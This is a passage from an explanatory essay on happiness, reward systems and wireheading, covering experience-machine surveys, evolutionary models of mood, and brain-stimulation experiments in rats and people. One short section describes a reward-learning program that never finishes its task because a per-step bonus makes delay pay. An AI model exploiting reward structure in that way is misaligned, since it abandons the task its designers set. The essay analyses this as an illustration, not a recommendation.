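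Smith also argued that no survey could succeed, because someone filling in a form can't adopt the state of mind of a person who really faces such a decision. Buscicchi replies that a detached judgement may be more rational than a frightened one. Smith's objection applies equally to Nozick, who also asked his readers to imagine the choice. If people can't tell from an imagined offer what they value, Nozick's argument fails along with the surveys.

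Surveying professional philosophers instead of students may not help much, even though philosophers ought to be better at keeping to the terms of a thought experiment. Guido Löhr gave philosophers and laypeople several versions of the case. According to Buscicchi's summary, the philosophers answered inconsistently across versions and were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople. Of those who chose reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of laypeople ignored part of the story or added to it, including one philosopher who explained, "I cannot ignore my husband and son."

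### When both lives are equally pleasant

Rach Cosker-Rowland thinks De Brigard and Weijers tested the wrong thing. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), she points out that someone can believe reality is good for people and still choose the machine for Boris, because he would enjoy himself so much more there. Such a person thinks pleasure matters more than contact with reality, but not that only pleasure matters. To test whether people give reality any weight, the two lives have to be equally pleasant.

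She rewrote Weijers's story accordingly. Boris has had half of his most enjoyable experiences in the machine and half in reality, and he will be equally happy whichever he chooses. The machine is safe and will not break down. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said that he should choose reality. Seven of the eight who chose the machine had either ticked the wrong box or thought, contrary to the story, that it would be safer or more pleasant.

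One difficulty is that participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist should. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) describe another, which they call the freebie problem, in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*. Someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should still choose reality for Boris, because he would lose no pleasure and there is a 1% chance that reality is better for him. So a near-unanimous vote for reality may show only that people are not completely certain that reality has no value in itself.

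But Cosker-Rowland's participants also had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. Most said that reality matters in itself, which is not how someone hedging against a remote possibility would normally put it. Buscicchi considers the missing answer a mistake that severely undermines the study, but the written explanations partly make up for it. They can't show how much pleasure people would give up for reality. The stories in which the machine is more pleasant are better evidence of that.

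| Story | Life they are used to | More pleasant life | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original, tested by Weijers | Reality | Machine | 16% of 79 |
| De Brigard, return to prison | Machine | Machine | 87% of 24 |
| De Brigard, return to Monaco | Machine | Reality | 50% of 24 |
| Weijers, choice for Boris | Half of each | Machine | 54.5% of 77 |
| Cosker-Rowland, choice for Boris | Half of each | Neither | 10% of 81 |

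The samples and wording differ, so small differences between the rows mean little, but the large ones are hard to explain if people care about only one thing. Nearly everyone would have connected in the original story if they cared only about pleasure, and hardly anyone would have chosen the machine for Boris when it was more pleasant if they cared only about reality. Cosker-Rowland uses the difference between the prison and Monaco versions to argue that people value both pleasure and reality but give more weight to pleasure. That explains why fewer people stayed when Monaco was on offer, but not why half still did. To explain that, she would have to add that people are also attached to a familiar life or to the people in it.

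### What the machine leaves unchanged

These results make it likely that many people value something besides how their lives feel. Whether that something is good for them depends on how far we should trust such preferences, and we can't settle that with a survey. The answers also don't show whether the source of a pleasure affects its value. Someone who chooses reality for Boris may think that enjoyment in the machine is worth less, or may be a pluralist who thinks it is just as good but wants him to have real friends as well.

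A survey could separate these views by varying only the pleasure. It might describe someone who will never leave the machine and ask how much an extra hour of joy would improve his life, then ask the same about someone outside. The surveys described here asked people to choose between whole lives, which contain friends and achievements as well as pleasure.

We can learn even less from the case about what would happen if someone altered a reward system. The machine changes what its user experiences, but not what she enjoys or wants. She takes pleasure in company and success for the same reasons as before, and in Weijers's stories she can still strive for a goal and feel grief. The machine that Inglis imagined in 2021 is different, because it supplies pure pleasure with no simulated world. Nozick also told readers to ignore who would service the machines, so the user can't starve by neglecting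 to eat. His thought experiment isolates the objection from source by leaving out everything the objection from danger is about.

In a variation that comes closer to changing the mind itself, Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with an experience pill, which makes life feel much better but leaves the taker's perception of the world intact. Acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. It may have risen partly because swallowing a pill is more familiar than floating in a tank. Buscicchi argues that the pill also poses a different choice, between pleasure and having feelings that suit the situation. For example, a man who took it would know that his mother had died, but might not grieve.

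The pill is therefore more like a raised baseline than like Nozick's machine, and about half of those asked were willing to take it. But they could only guess how it would affect their behaviour. Their willingness to take it is no evidence that someone who felt wonderful all the time would still see a doctor about a lump in his neck.

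## What evolution's allocation of reward does

A person who never worries avoids distress, but may also ignore a symptom that should send them to a doctor. In 2007 the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker published a mathematical model of how natural selection would allocate happiness in a creature whose feelings guide its choices. The model offers an explanation of why happiness fades and why other people's success can hurt. With some further calculation, it also predicts what would happen if someone altered the allocation.

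### A forager paid in happiness

The simplest form of the model appears in an early draft. Rayo and Becker (2004), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness*, treat natural selection as if it were an employer who can't watch a worker and can only pay her by results. The pay is happiness. Suppose the worker is a woman gathering fruit. Her effort is e, and the amount of fruit she brings home is

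y = π(e) + z

where π(e) is the amount she can expect from that effort and z is luck, which averages zero. More effort brings more fruit, but each extra bit of effort adds less than the one before. Small strokes of luck are more common than large ones.

V(y) is the happiness she feels on bringing home y. It lies between 0 and 1, because a body can produce only so much joy or misery. She chooses her effort to make

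E[V(y)] − e

as large as possible. E[V(y)] is the happiness she can expect, and the model subtracts e because effort uses up time and energy that she could have spent on something else.

According to Rayo and Becker, evolution made foragers enjoy finding fruit, rather than automatically climb a particular tree, because the right tree changes from day to day. A forager can see where the fruit is, but her genes can't encode its location in advance, so it works better for her to decide for herself how to look for it.

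Genes spread if they give their carriers a V that makes them gather more fruit. Rayo and Becker prove that the most effective V is a single step. A gatherer feels the maximum happiness of 1 if her haul is at least what she should expect when working as hard as selection can make her, and 0 if it is smaller. If she slackens slightly, every haul below the expected one becomes a little more likely and every haul above it a little less likely. She therefore loses the most happiness by slackening if V gives her none for the hauls that became more likely and the maximum for the others.

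For example, suppose a careful search brings in 10 fruits on average and a casual one brings in 9, and the extra effort of searching carefully is equivalent to losing 0.12 in happiness. The number of fruits varies around these averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. If her happiness jumps from 0 to 1 at 10 fruits, she reaches that step on 50% of days by searching carefully and on 31% by searching casually. Searching carefully therefore adds 0.19 to her average happiness, which is more than the 0.12 she loses in effort, so she does it. If happiness instead rose steadily from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 20 fruits, the extra fruit would add only 0.05, and she would search casually. She would also search casually if the step were at 6 fruits, because she would reach it on 98% of days with care and on 93% without.

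In a later draft, *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2005), Rayo and Becker derive the same step by assuming instead that the forager can't detect very small differences in how happy two plans would make her. They compare happiness to an eye, whose pupil widens in the dark so that small differences in brightness become visible. The forager's range of feeling is limited, so it helps her genes most when it is concentrated on the outcomes that distinguish good choices from slightly worse ones.

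People are not always either elated or miserable. Rayo and Becker point out that V would be smoother if extreme feelings were possible but strained the body more as they intensified. They also describe only the end point of selection among hunter-gatherers, and warn that modern conditions have changed much faster than people could evolve.

### Why happiness fades and other people's success hurts

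Suppose the forager moves to a richer valley, where a careful search brings in 20 fruits and a casual one 19. On the first day she expects 10, brings home 20 and is delighted. If the step stayed at 10, she would reach it almost every day even with a casual search, so searching carefully would no longer be worth the effort. Selection therefore favours a step that moves up to about 20. After it moves, she is happy on half her days, as she was in the old valley, even though she has twice as much fruit.

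In the model, hedonic adaptation arises when good and bad conditions tend to last. Yesterday's haul is then the best predictor of today's, so the step is set at yesterday's haul, and only surprises affect how she feels.

Other people's hauls also help indicate how well she searched. A haul of 15 fruits suggests that she searched badly if everyone else brought home 20, but well if they brought home 10. Comparing her haul with the average removes the luck that all the foragers share, such as the weather, and leaves a better measure of how well she chose. Rayo and Becker conclude that selection would favour foragers who feel bad when others do better. They make an exception for friends and relatives, because helping them can be one of a forager's goals.

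More surprisingly, the model predicts that envy fades. When conditions tend to last, the step is her previous haul plus the latest change in the average. Suppose she keeps bringing home 10 fruits while the average rises from 10 to 20 and stays there. On the first day the step is 10 + 10 = 20, and she falls far short of it. On the second day the average doesn't change, so the step returns to 10 and she feels no worse than she did before her neighbours prospered.

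Rayo and Becker inferred from separate findings about income that envy fades. They had no study that followed envious people over time. People adapt to their own pay rises, and they are less satisfied when those around them earn more. If they adapted to their own rises but never to other people's, economic growth would make everyone steadily less happy, and the studies Rayo and Becker cite found no such decline. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on several findings all being right. The rest of the model explains facts they already knew when they built it, which supports the model less than a successful prediction would.

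### Altering the forager's happiness

Rayo and Becker don't discuss what would happen if someone changed V. The results below are an inference from their model.

Raising the baseline means adding a constant, c, to V. The forager then chooses her effort to maximise

E[V(y) + c] − e = E[V(y)] − e + c

Since c is the same whatever she does, the effort that was best before is still best. Suppose c is 0.5, so her good days are worth 1.5 and her bad days 0.5. Searching carefully still gives her 0.19 more happiness than searching casually, so she still searches carefully. In this model, effort depends on the difference between good and bad days, not their ratio.

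Her adaptation would not undo the change either, because it alters how much fruit makes a good day, but not how happy a good day makes her. Moving to a richer valley makes her happier only until she gets used to it, whereas adding a constant makes her happier permanently. The model leaves out any further mechanism that might pull people's mood back down.

An evolved V already uses the whole range from 0 to 1, so adding 0.5 to everything requires a body that can produce 1.5. Suppose a treatment meant to raise her baseline lifts her bad days to 0.5 but can't lift her good days above 1. The gap between them is now half as large, so searching carefully adds only 0.095. That is less than the 0.12 the effort subtracts, so she stops searching carefully. She is happier on average than before but brings home less fruit.

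Complete flattening gives her the same happiness whatever she brings home. If V is always 1, searching can't make her happier than staying in bed, which takes no effort, so her optimal level of effort falls to zero. She is as happy as the model allows, but only until the food runs out, because she no longer searches for more.

Changing what she is rewarded for redirects her effort. If her reward depends on finding smooth pebbles instead of fruit, she will search for pebbles as carefully as she used to search for fruit. If pebbles are as easy to find as fruit was, she will be just as happy, at least until hunger affects her.

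All of these results assume that she wants things only as much as she expects to like them, which isn't always true of people.

### When adding a constant changes what is best

Adding a constant to the forager's reward doesn't change her choices, because she receives it whatever she does. This would no longer hold if her choices determined how long she kept receiving it.

For example, a computer program might receive a reward of 10 for finishing a task. Finishing ends the episode, so the program receives no further reward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value to the program by 0.9. Finishing at once is worth 10 and never finishing is worth 0, so the program finishes.

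Now add 2 for every step, including the last. Finishing at once is worth 10 + 2 = 12. Never finishing is worth

2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20

so the program never finishes. Even a single step's delay pays, since earning 2 now and finishing on the next step is worth 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8.

A smaller constant would have been harmless. If the program received 1 per step, finishing at once would be worth 11 and never finishing would be worth 10. A constant of 2 would also have been harmless if the program had kept receiving it after finishing, because finishing at once would then be worth 10 + 20 = 30.

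People are usually in the last of these situations. Someone with a raised baseline would still have it after filing her tax return, so it would give her no reason to put it off. Choices that affect how long she lives are an exception. If every hour is more pleasant, she has more to lose by dying, so she might refuse to swim out to a drowning stranger when she would once have gone. She might also take better care of her health.

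### Programs that are hard to satisfy

Rayo and Becker's forager already knows roughly what each search will bring. Most creatures have to learn this by trial and error, and changing their rewards can affect how they learn. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) studied this in *The pursuit of happiness*, using simple computer programs that learned from reward while looking for food on a grid.

The researchers distinguished the score the designer cares about from the reward the program learns from. In most of the worlds they tested, a program scored 1 for each step it spent on the food square, lost 1 on a poisoned square and scored 0 elsewhere. The reward could combine the score itself, the score minus the program's learned expectation for that move, and the score minus a fixed aspiration level. They tried 1,330 ways of weighting these three components and a range of aspiration levels in 100 versions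 of each world, then compared the best program of each type.

| World (7 by 7 squares) | Score alone | Compared with aspiration | Compared with aspiration and expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put, and so can the program | 1,322 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Program moves to a random square after each find | 383 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Aspiration helps by making the program explore. A program that learns from the score alone starts by valuing untried squares at 0 and gets 0 on every empty square, so until it finds food, it doesn't favor new squares over old ones and wanders. A program with an aspiration level of 0.9 gets −0.9 on each empty square, so it soon values the squares it has visited below those it hasn't and moves to new ones.

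A program that learns from the score alone also adapts slowly when the food moves. In a version with only four squares, such a program would eventually value the food square at 100, while one with an aspiration level of 0.95 would value it at 5. After the food disappeared, the second program soon left, but the first stayed for a long time because its high estimate took many unrewarded steps to fall.

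Dubey and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that a program's happiness is the reward it learns from. On that assumption, the most successful programs were usually somewhat unhappy. A program with an aspiration level of −0.1 would be happier, because it would get a reward of 0.1 for standing on an empty square, but it would probably never find the food.

This is compatible with the result for the forager, even though subtracting an aspiration level amounts to adding a negative constant to every reward. The program isn't given a final step in these worlds, so the constant doesn't change which behaviour is best. It changes how quickly the program learns that behaviour, because it lowers the estimated value of squares the program has tried while leaving the initial estimate for untried squares at 0. For the same reason, raising every reward could make a creature settle too soon for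 what it already knows. This need not happen if the creature also expected to feel better in places it had never been, as a person with a raised baseline presumably would.

Being hard to satisfy also had drawbacks. In a larger 13 by 13 grid, where food was harder to reach, a program that relied on aspiration alone sometimes learned to avoid the food. Each time it reached the food, it went back to a starting area that it had learned to assign a very low value, so it took long detours to delay its return. Taking expectations into account as well reduced the problem and raised the average score from 132 to 145.

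In another experiment, the programs chose repeatedly among ten options with almost equal rewards. Those with aspirations scored no better than the one without, and they were less happy throughout. When the options changed constantly, an aspiration level that kept rising produced the highest scores and steadily growing dissatisfaction.

These simulations show that dissatisfaction can help a simple learner, but not that every learner needs it. In a test with ten options whose payoffs varied more widely but did not change over time, a standard method that deliberately tries options it has little information about scored 4,876, against 4,796 for the best program with aspirations. A designer who wants a mind to explore could therefore build in curiosity about the unfamiliar and leave out dissatisfaction. The method did worse than the programs with aspirations after a sudden change in payoffs,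 though its inventors had not designed it for changing payoffs.

The researchers also chose the rewards by systematic search rather than letting the programs evolve, so the results show only what selection could have favoured. None of the programs could adjust its own happiness. Dubey and colleagues suggest that a program that could do so might make itself happier after reaching a satisfactory level of performance, and so be both successful and happy.

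### Useful low mood and harmful good mood

The American psychiatrist Randolph Nesse has argued for decades that bad feelings are often useful. In *Natural selection and the elusiveness of happiness* (2004), he complains that researchers have concentrated on the harm done by bad feelings and the benefits of good ones, and have largely neglected cases in which a bad feeling helps or an unwarranted good feeling is dangerous.

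Nesse's main example of a useful bad feeling is low mood. In *Explaining depression* (2009), he proposes that mood matches people's effort to how favourable their situation is. Suppose a forager has searched the same hillside for a week and found almost nothing. Discouragement makes her search less, which saves energy, and may lead her to try somewhere else. If she felt cheerful about the hillside, she might keep searching it until she was too weak to leave. A good mood is useful on a hillside full of fruit, where more effort brings more food.

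Nesse thinks low mood can be useful, but he does not claim the same of clinical depression. He thinks low mood can turn into depression when someone can't give up a goal she can't reach. For example, a woman who has spent ten years trying to become a concert pianist may be unable to succeed or to stop. Her low mood then continues without serving its useful purpose.

Nesse and Ellsworth (2009), in *Evolution, Emotions, and Emotional Disorders*, extend the argument to emotions in general. They describe each emotion as a special mode of operation that adjusts many responses at once to suit a situation our ancestors often faced. Bad feelings are useful in situations that threaten fitness, and good feelings in situations that offer a chance to increase it.

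A simulation in *Between Pleasure and Contentment* (Gao and Edelman, 2016) supports the idea that the best balance depends on the surroundings. The researchers placed 400 simulated foragers on a map and let the better-fed half reproduce, passing on their settings for happiness. On maps that contained only food, foragers did better if good events raised their long-term happiness more than bad events lowered it. On maps that also contained poison, the opposite setting did better. Unlike the programs Dubey and colleagues tested, these foragers competed over many generations, but they could not learn during their lives.

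Evidence about people is thinner. Gruber (2011) reviewed research on the conditions under which happiness might be harmful, and noted that earlier researchers had left its disadvantages relatively unexplored. Dubey and colleagues mention a finding that people who are slightly less happy than the happiest tend to have higher incomes and more education. That could be because mild dissatisfaction makes people work harder, or because demanding careers make people a little less happy.

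Even if Nesse is right about what bad feelings are for, many episodes of them may be useless. Suppose that running from a rustle in the grass uses 1 unit of a forager's energy, and that a lion attack would harm her as much as losing 1,000 units. Running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 1,000. A forager with the best possible level of fear would therefore run from hundreds of harmless rustles for every lion. Someone who knew that there was no lion would help her by removing her fear.

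It can be hard to judge whether a bad feeling is still useful. *What Good Is Feeling Bad?* (Nesse, 1991) describes a woman who asked Nesse to renew her antidepressant prescription. She had been taking the drug to lose weight and said she had not been unusually depressed before. She said it made her more confident and energetic, and she no longer felt uncomfortable with strangers at parties. Her discomfort may have been a false alarm, left over from a time when offending a stranger could be fatal, or it may have stopped her from saying things she would regret. We can't determine which from her report that she felt better.

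### Why have we not already evolved that way?

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose a general test for such cases. They ask of any proposed improvement to human beings why we have not already evolved to have it, and they call this question the evolutionary optimality challenge. Evolution has produced brains more complex than anything engineers have built, so anyone who claims to have found an easy improvement should explain why selection did not produce it first. Bostrom and Sandberg think good explanations fall into three categories.

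The first is changed trade-offs. Selection fitted our ancestors to the conditions they lived in, and some of those conditions have changed. For example, the brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy. When food was scarce, the benefits of extra mental energy might not have justified the calories it required, but most people in rich countries can now easily get those calories.

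The pleasure we take in sugar no longer suits our surroundings. When high-calorie food was hard to find, people who craved it were more likely to survive a lean season. Where chocolate bars are always within reach, the same craving leads to obesity and diabetes. Addictive drugs are also new, so our ancestors faced no selection pressure to evolve resistance to them.

Comparison with other people may also work badly today, if Rayo and Becker are right about its purpose. A forager could judge how much fruit was available to her by looking at what a dozen neighbours had gathered on the same hillside. An office worker who sees a film star's holiday photographs learns very little about how well he is doing his job, but he may still feel that he has fallen short.

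The second is value discordance, which means that selection favours whatever increases fitness, while people also care about other things. Contraception, for example, reduces the number of children people have, and many people value it for that reason. The same applies to happiness. According to *Randolph M. Nesse, Good Reasons for Bad Feelings*, a review of his book, Nesse wrote that selection maximised reproduction "at enormous costs to human happiness". If so, we may be able to improve on evolution's work by our own standards, even though we are much worse engineers. Bostrom and Sandberg compare us to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could turn one into a crude rainwater tank.

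The third explanation is evolutionary restrictions, meaning that people have tools and materials that were never available to natural selection. Surgeons can fit a titanium hip joint, for example, which no animal could evolve. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution with this explanation, because evolution has often achieved by primitive means what modern technology still can't.

#### A warning, not a prohibition

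If none of the three explanations fits a proposal, Bostrom and Sandberg say we should suspect a large hidden drawback. Their example is drugs that reduce the need for sleep. If people evolved to sleep only to save energy, sleeping less would now require little more than extra food. But sleep has other functions, which researchers understand poorly, so a drug that kept people awake might do harm in ways nobody thought to measure.

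The challenge can't show that a change would be bad. It requires an explanation, and some proposals have a good one. But a good explanation doesn't show that a particular method is safe. Bostrom and Sandberg think we have no general reason to keep our present appetite for sugar and fat, but an aversion to unhealthy food might be safer than a general loss of appetite, and we would have to test both to find out.

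Raising baseline mood, one of the enhancements they discuss, has a promising answer to the challenge if the inference from Rayo and Becker's model is correct. A forager whose happiness ranged from 1 to 2 would gather just as much fruit as one whose happiness ranged from 0 to 1. Selection would not favour her, although her life would be much more pleasant, which makes this a very pure case of value discordance. Changed trade-offs might also help, since Rayo and Becker suggest that a body capable of stronger emotions would need more energy, which is now easier to supply.

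A less encouraging explanation is that our ancestors' bad moods were useful and some of ours still are. A treatment that removed these useful moods would then do hidden harm, even if everyone who took it felt better. To choose between these explanations, we need to know what moods do. Nesse called research on this urgent in *Natural selection and the elusiveness of happiness*, as a basis for deciding how to use new technologies for changing mood.

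Flattening is harder to defend on any of these grounds. Bostrom and Sandberg stress that what people value and what increases fitness overlap a good deal, since people want to be healthy and to see well. A forager who no longer cared whether she found fruit would be less fit and worse off by her own standards. To justify flattening her happiness, someone would have to supply the food and protection she used to get by caring, for the rest of her life.

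## Electrodes in the reward system

In the 1950s, psychologists found that rats would work frantically for a brief electric current in their own brains, though it did them no good. Later experiments cast doubt on the obvious explanation, that the current felt wonderful. That explanation fits Rayo and Becker's model, in which a forager wants things exactly as much as she expects to like them. Futurists use the term "wireheading" for stimulating a reward system directly instead of through the activities that normally trigger it. Even the philosopher David Pearce, who hopes to abolish suffering through biotechnology, rejects wireheading.

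### Rats that kept pressing

The discovery began when the American psychologist James Olds let a rat with an electrode in its brain wander about an open enclosure. He could press a button to give it a quarter of a second of current. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last shock. Olds and Peter Milner then put rats in a cage with a lever that switched on the current, and counted how often each rat pressed it. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that rats learned to work for current in several parts of the brain, including the septal area, deep in the front half.

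Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook illustration, cites a 1956 article by Olds. Some of his rats pressed a lever for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, or more than once a second.

Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, thinks it impossible to overstate the influence of this work. Psychologists of the time explained learning by reinforcement, meaning anything that makes an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done. The current was plainly a reinforcer, but that alone didn't show that the rats enjoyed it. A man waiting for exam results may reload a web page two hundred times without enjoying it.

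Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, let hungry rats press a lever for food only during a limited period each day, when they could also press for electrical stimulation. Some rats spent so much of that period on stimulation that they starved. The electrode gave them a strong motive to seek something that provides no food, as a reward for smooth pebbles would give the forager.

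The result of this experiment depends on its conditions, although people often retell it as proof that an animal with access to direct stimulation will starve. Suppose the period lasts an hour and a rat needs 40 minutes of it to earn enough food. If the rat spends only half an hour a day pressing for stimulation, it will slowly starve. With food in its cage all day, it could press for just as long and eat afterwards. The rats in the experiment also had little else to do and no other rats to distract them.

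A rat could have kept pressing the stimulation lever even if the current was no more pleasant than food. A rat that eats becomes full and stops wanting to eat. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* mentions brain stimulation as one of very few rewards that may lack this phase of satisfaction, particularly when it activates the brain's dopamine systems directly. A rat that started with the stimulation lever might therefore have had nothing to make it stop and switch to the food lever.

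### What people did and what they reported

Unlike rats, people can describe what brain stimulation feels like. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began putting electrodes into patients' brains in 1950. Most came from the back wards of state mental hospitals. Heath claimed stimulating the septal area could relieve depression and delusions, sometimes for a long time.

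Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* describes Heath's most notorious case, a 24-year-old gay man known as B-19. The man had epilepsy and depression, and was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. Heath gave him a device with buttons that stimulated different parts of his brain. In one three-hour session, B-19 stimulated his septal area 1,200 times, about once every nine seconds. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth towards others and sexual arousal, and protested whenever Heath took the device away.

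Heath then tried to make B-19 heterosexual by reassigning his sexual pleasure from men to women. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) describes using the states that stimulation produced to start heterosexual arousal. Heath showed B-19 a heterosexual pornographic film, and later paid a prostitute $50 to have sex with him in the laboratory while the electrodes were connected.

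The experiment was unethical. B-19's sexuality was not an illness, and a man in custody cannot easily refuse treatment. *The man who fried gay people's brains* (Colvile, 2016) quotes Alan Baumeister, the leading academic expert on Heath, who called the Tulane experiments "dubious and precarious" even by the standards of their time. One of Heath's colleagues, John Goethe, maintains that B-19 himself had asked for help with his sexuality. That would make his consent less doubtful, but the treatment would still have been unreasonable.

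The treatment probably didn't work, either. Heath told an interviewer in 1972 that B-19 was living an exclusively heterosexual life, though Heath's own paper recorded that B-19 later had sex with men twice. Goethe, who knew B-19, remembered him as "sort of asexual" and discontented about many things. Colvile concludes that the current may have aroused him for a while without changing his basic nature.

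Pressing a button also may not have meant that a patient felt pleasure. The psychologist Elliot Valenstein, who criticised Heath for working without proper controls, interviewed people who told him that many of the patients stimulated themselves only because they thought Heath wanted them to. Heath himself reported in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) that patients would press at high rates for reasons other than pleasure. He also admitted that septal stimulation tended to amplify emotions rather than create them, and that it had much less effect on people who were already contented.

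#### A woman who asked for less

The best-documented case of compulsive self-stimulation began as a treatment for pain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who could adjust the current to an electrode in her thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays sensations to the cortex. She soon found that the stimulation produced erotic sensations, though it never brought her to orgasm. The sensations were strongest when she left the current at 75% of the maximum and added short bursts at full power.

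Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reproduces part of the case report. At her worst, the patient stimulated herself all day, neglecting to wash and ignoring her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and often tampered with the device to get more current. She carried on despite several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. During stimulation, the left side of her body became weak and numb and her verbal abilities deteriorated, though tasks involving shapes and space became easier. In the last two years described, she had frequent anxiety attacks, felt detached from herself, drank compulsively and was almost completely inactive.

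At times she begged to have her access to the stimulator limited, but each time she soon demanded it back. She was like the walker drawn into the bakery against her own resolution, except that the stimulator was always available. She reported pleasure, so she felt some liking as well as wanting. But sexual arousal that never reaches orgasm is partly a state of wanting more, and it would have given her little reason to stop.

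Portenoy and colleagues concluded from one woman's case that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. One case is enough to show that this can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often, because doctors publish such cases for being unusual. In 2005, doctors described a man with Parkinson's disease who found that switching his stimulator on and off gave him a sensation like morphine. Mind Hacks mentions that he became fond of it, but doesn't mention any serious harm to his life.

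### Why "pleasure centre" is a disputed name

Olds called the places where rats would stimulate themselves pleasure centres, and the name stuck. In Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, Kringelbach and Berridge suggest that activating them may produce only craving, and that this craving drives the frantic pressing. Counting presses can't show whether a rat feels pleasure or only craving, because it would press often in either case. Researchers need a sign of liking that doesn't depend on how hard the animal works.

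Berridge's laboratory studies whether an animal likes a taste by watching its face. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, explain that a human baby less than a day old relaxes its face and licks its lips at a sweet taste, but makes a disgusted expression at a bitter one. Apes and monkeys react similarly. Rats lick their lips and stick out their tongues rhythmically for sugar, and gape and shake their heads at something bitter. To test whether a treatment changes liking, an experimenter can put sugar solution in a rat's mouth and count these movements. The rat doesn't have to seek out the sugar, so a loss of motivation shouldn't affect the count.

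#### Changing dopamine

The experimenters used this method to test dopamine, a chemical messenger that many scientists once believed produced pleasure. Rats given drugs that block dopamine make less effort to get sweet food, as if someone had watered it down. But when the sugar is in their mouths, their faces show as much liking as before. Their faces still show this liking even after researchers destroy the whole dopamine pathway that serves reward. Berridge suspected that dopamine was responsible for wanting and had nothing to do with liking. BBC's *The science of addiction* reports that the idea was so wild that for a long time he didn't really believe it.

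Those experiments show that a rat can like sugar without dopamine, but they don't show whether extra dopamine would increase its liking. Researchers have tested this in mutant mice with unusually high levels of dopamine between their brain cells. These mice run to a sweet reward more readily than ordinary mice do, but their faces show no more liking when they taste it. According to the theory of incentive sensitisation, addictive drugs can also cause a lasting increase in wanting without an increase in liking.

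If the electrodes excited dopamine systems, Olds's rats could have pressed thousands of times an hour without enjoying it much. This is an inference, because Olds had no measure of liking other than the pressing. A current also excites the cells and fibres near the electrode's tip, so it may have produced only wanting at one site and wanting with some pleasure at another. The reports of B-19 and Portenoy's patient, if we believe them, fit wanting with some pleasure.

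#### Small sites that increase liking

When researchers inject a tiny amount of an opioid, a drug that acts on the same receptors as morphine and the brain's own opioids, into certain sites in a rat's brain, the rat's liking reactions to sugar increase by more than 200%. They call these sites hedonic hotspots. There are hotspots in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, two structures in the reward system, and in the prefrontal cortex. Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* compares what the hotspots do to varnishing, because they add a gloss of pleasure to the mere sensation of sweetness.

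Most of the nucleus accumbens is not a hotspot. At nearby coldspots, the same injection reduces liking reactions to sugar by about half. According to a caption in *The Psychology of Desire* (Guilford Press, 2015), the injections increased the motivation to eat throughout the pictured areas of the nucleus accumbens, including those where liking stayed the same or fell. A rat injected at a coldspot therefore wants food more but likes it less. An engineer who judged the injection by how eagerly the rat ate would conclude that it worked equally well everywhere.

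Rats also learn to prefer a place where they have received opioids in a hotspot, and to avoid one where they received them in a coldspot. This agrees with the evidence from their facial reactions, but it is weaker evidence of pleasure, because Olds's first rat also kept returning to one place, and researchers dispute whether it was enjoying itself.

### Whether a rat's face shows pleasure

Researchers can film a rat licking its lips, but the film can't show whether the rat feels anything. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who spent years studying fear in rats, now thinks scientists can't determine whether animals feel emotions or merely react. He assumes their reactions are unconscious until someone shows otherwise, and considers what people say about their feelings the best evidence of emotion.

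Berridge replies that this applies a double standard. We can't be certain of other people's feelings either, and we accept what they tell us because we assume their minds resemble ours. Neuroscientists still disagree about which brain circuits consciousness requires, so LeDoux can't assume that rats lack them. This argument is a good reason not to deny that rats feel pleasure, but it is not evidence that they do.

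Berridge's own evidence makes it harder to infer feelings from facial reactions. In an experiment he describes, thirsty people saw happy faces, flashed too briefly for them to notice. They then poured themselves more of a fruit drink, drank more of it and offered to pay more for it than people who saw neutral faces. Angry faces had the opposite effect. Neither changed how the participants rated their mood. If a pleasant reaction can affect people's behaviour without their feeling it, the same could happen in a rat that licks its lips.

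Another worry is that the licking might be only a reflex, since the basic circuits for it are in the brainstem, which also controls breathing and swallowing. Berridge and Kringelbach answer that higher parts of the brain regulate it. The same taste produces fewer signs of liking in a rat that has eaten its fill, and a rat can learn to show disgust at a taste it used to like. A reflex wouldn't change in these ways, so the rat's expression appears to show how good the food is for it at that moment.

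The experiments also concern taste, but the pleasures that people hope to give future minds include friendship and music. Brain scans suggest that food, sex, drugs, music and seeing loved ones activate much the same regions, so findings about sugar may apply more widely. However, scans don't show which of the active regions cause the pleasure, and they may miss small differences between pleasures.

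These doubts matter more to the hedonist than to the engineer. A treatment that changes a rat's effort without changing its facial expressions is enough to show that wanting and liking are separable parts of a reward system, whatever the rat feels. But a hedonist can show that an injection in a hotspot makes the world better only if the rat feels the pleasure.

### One man's happiness, volt by volt

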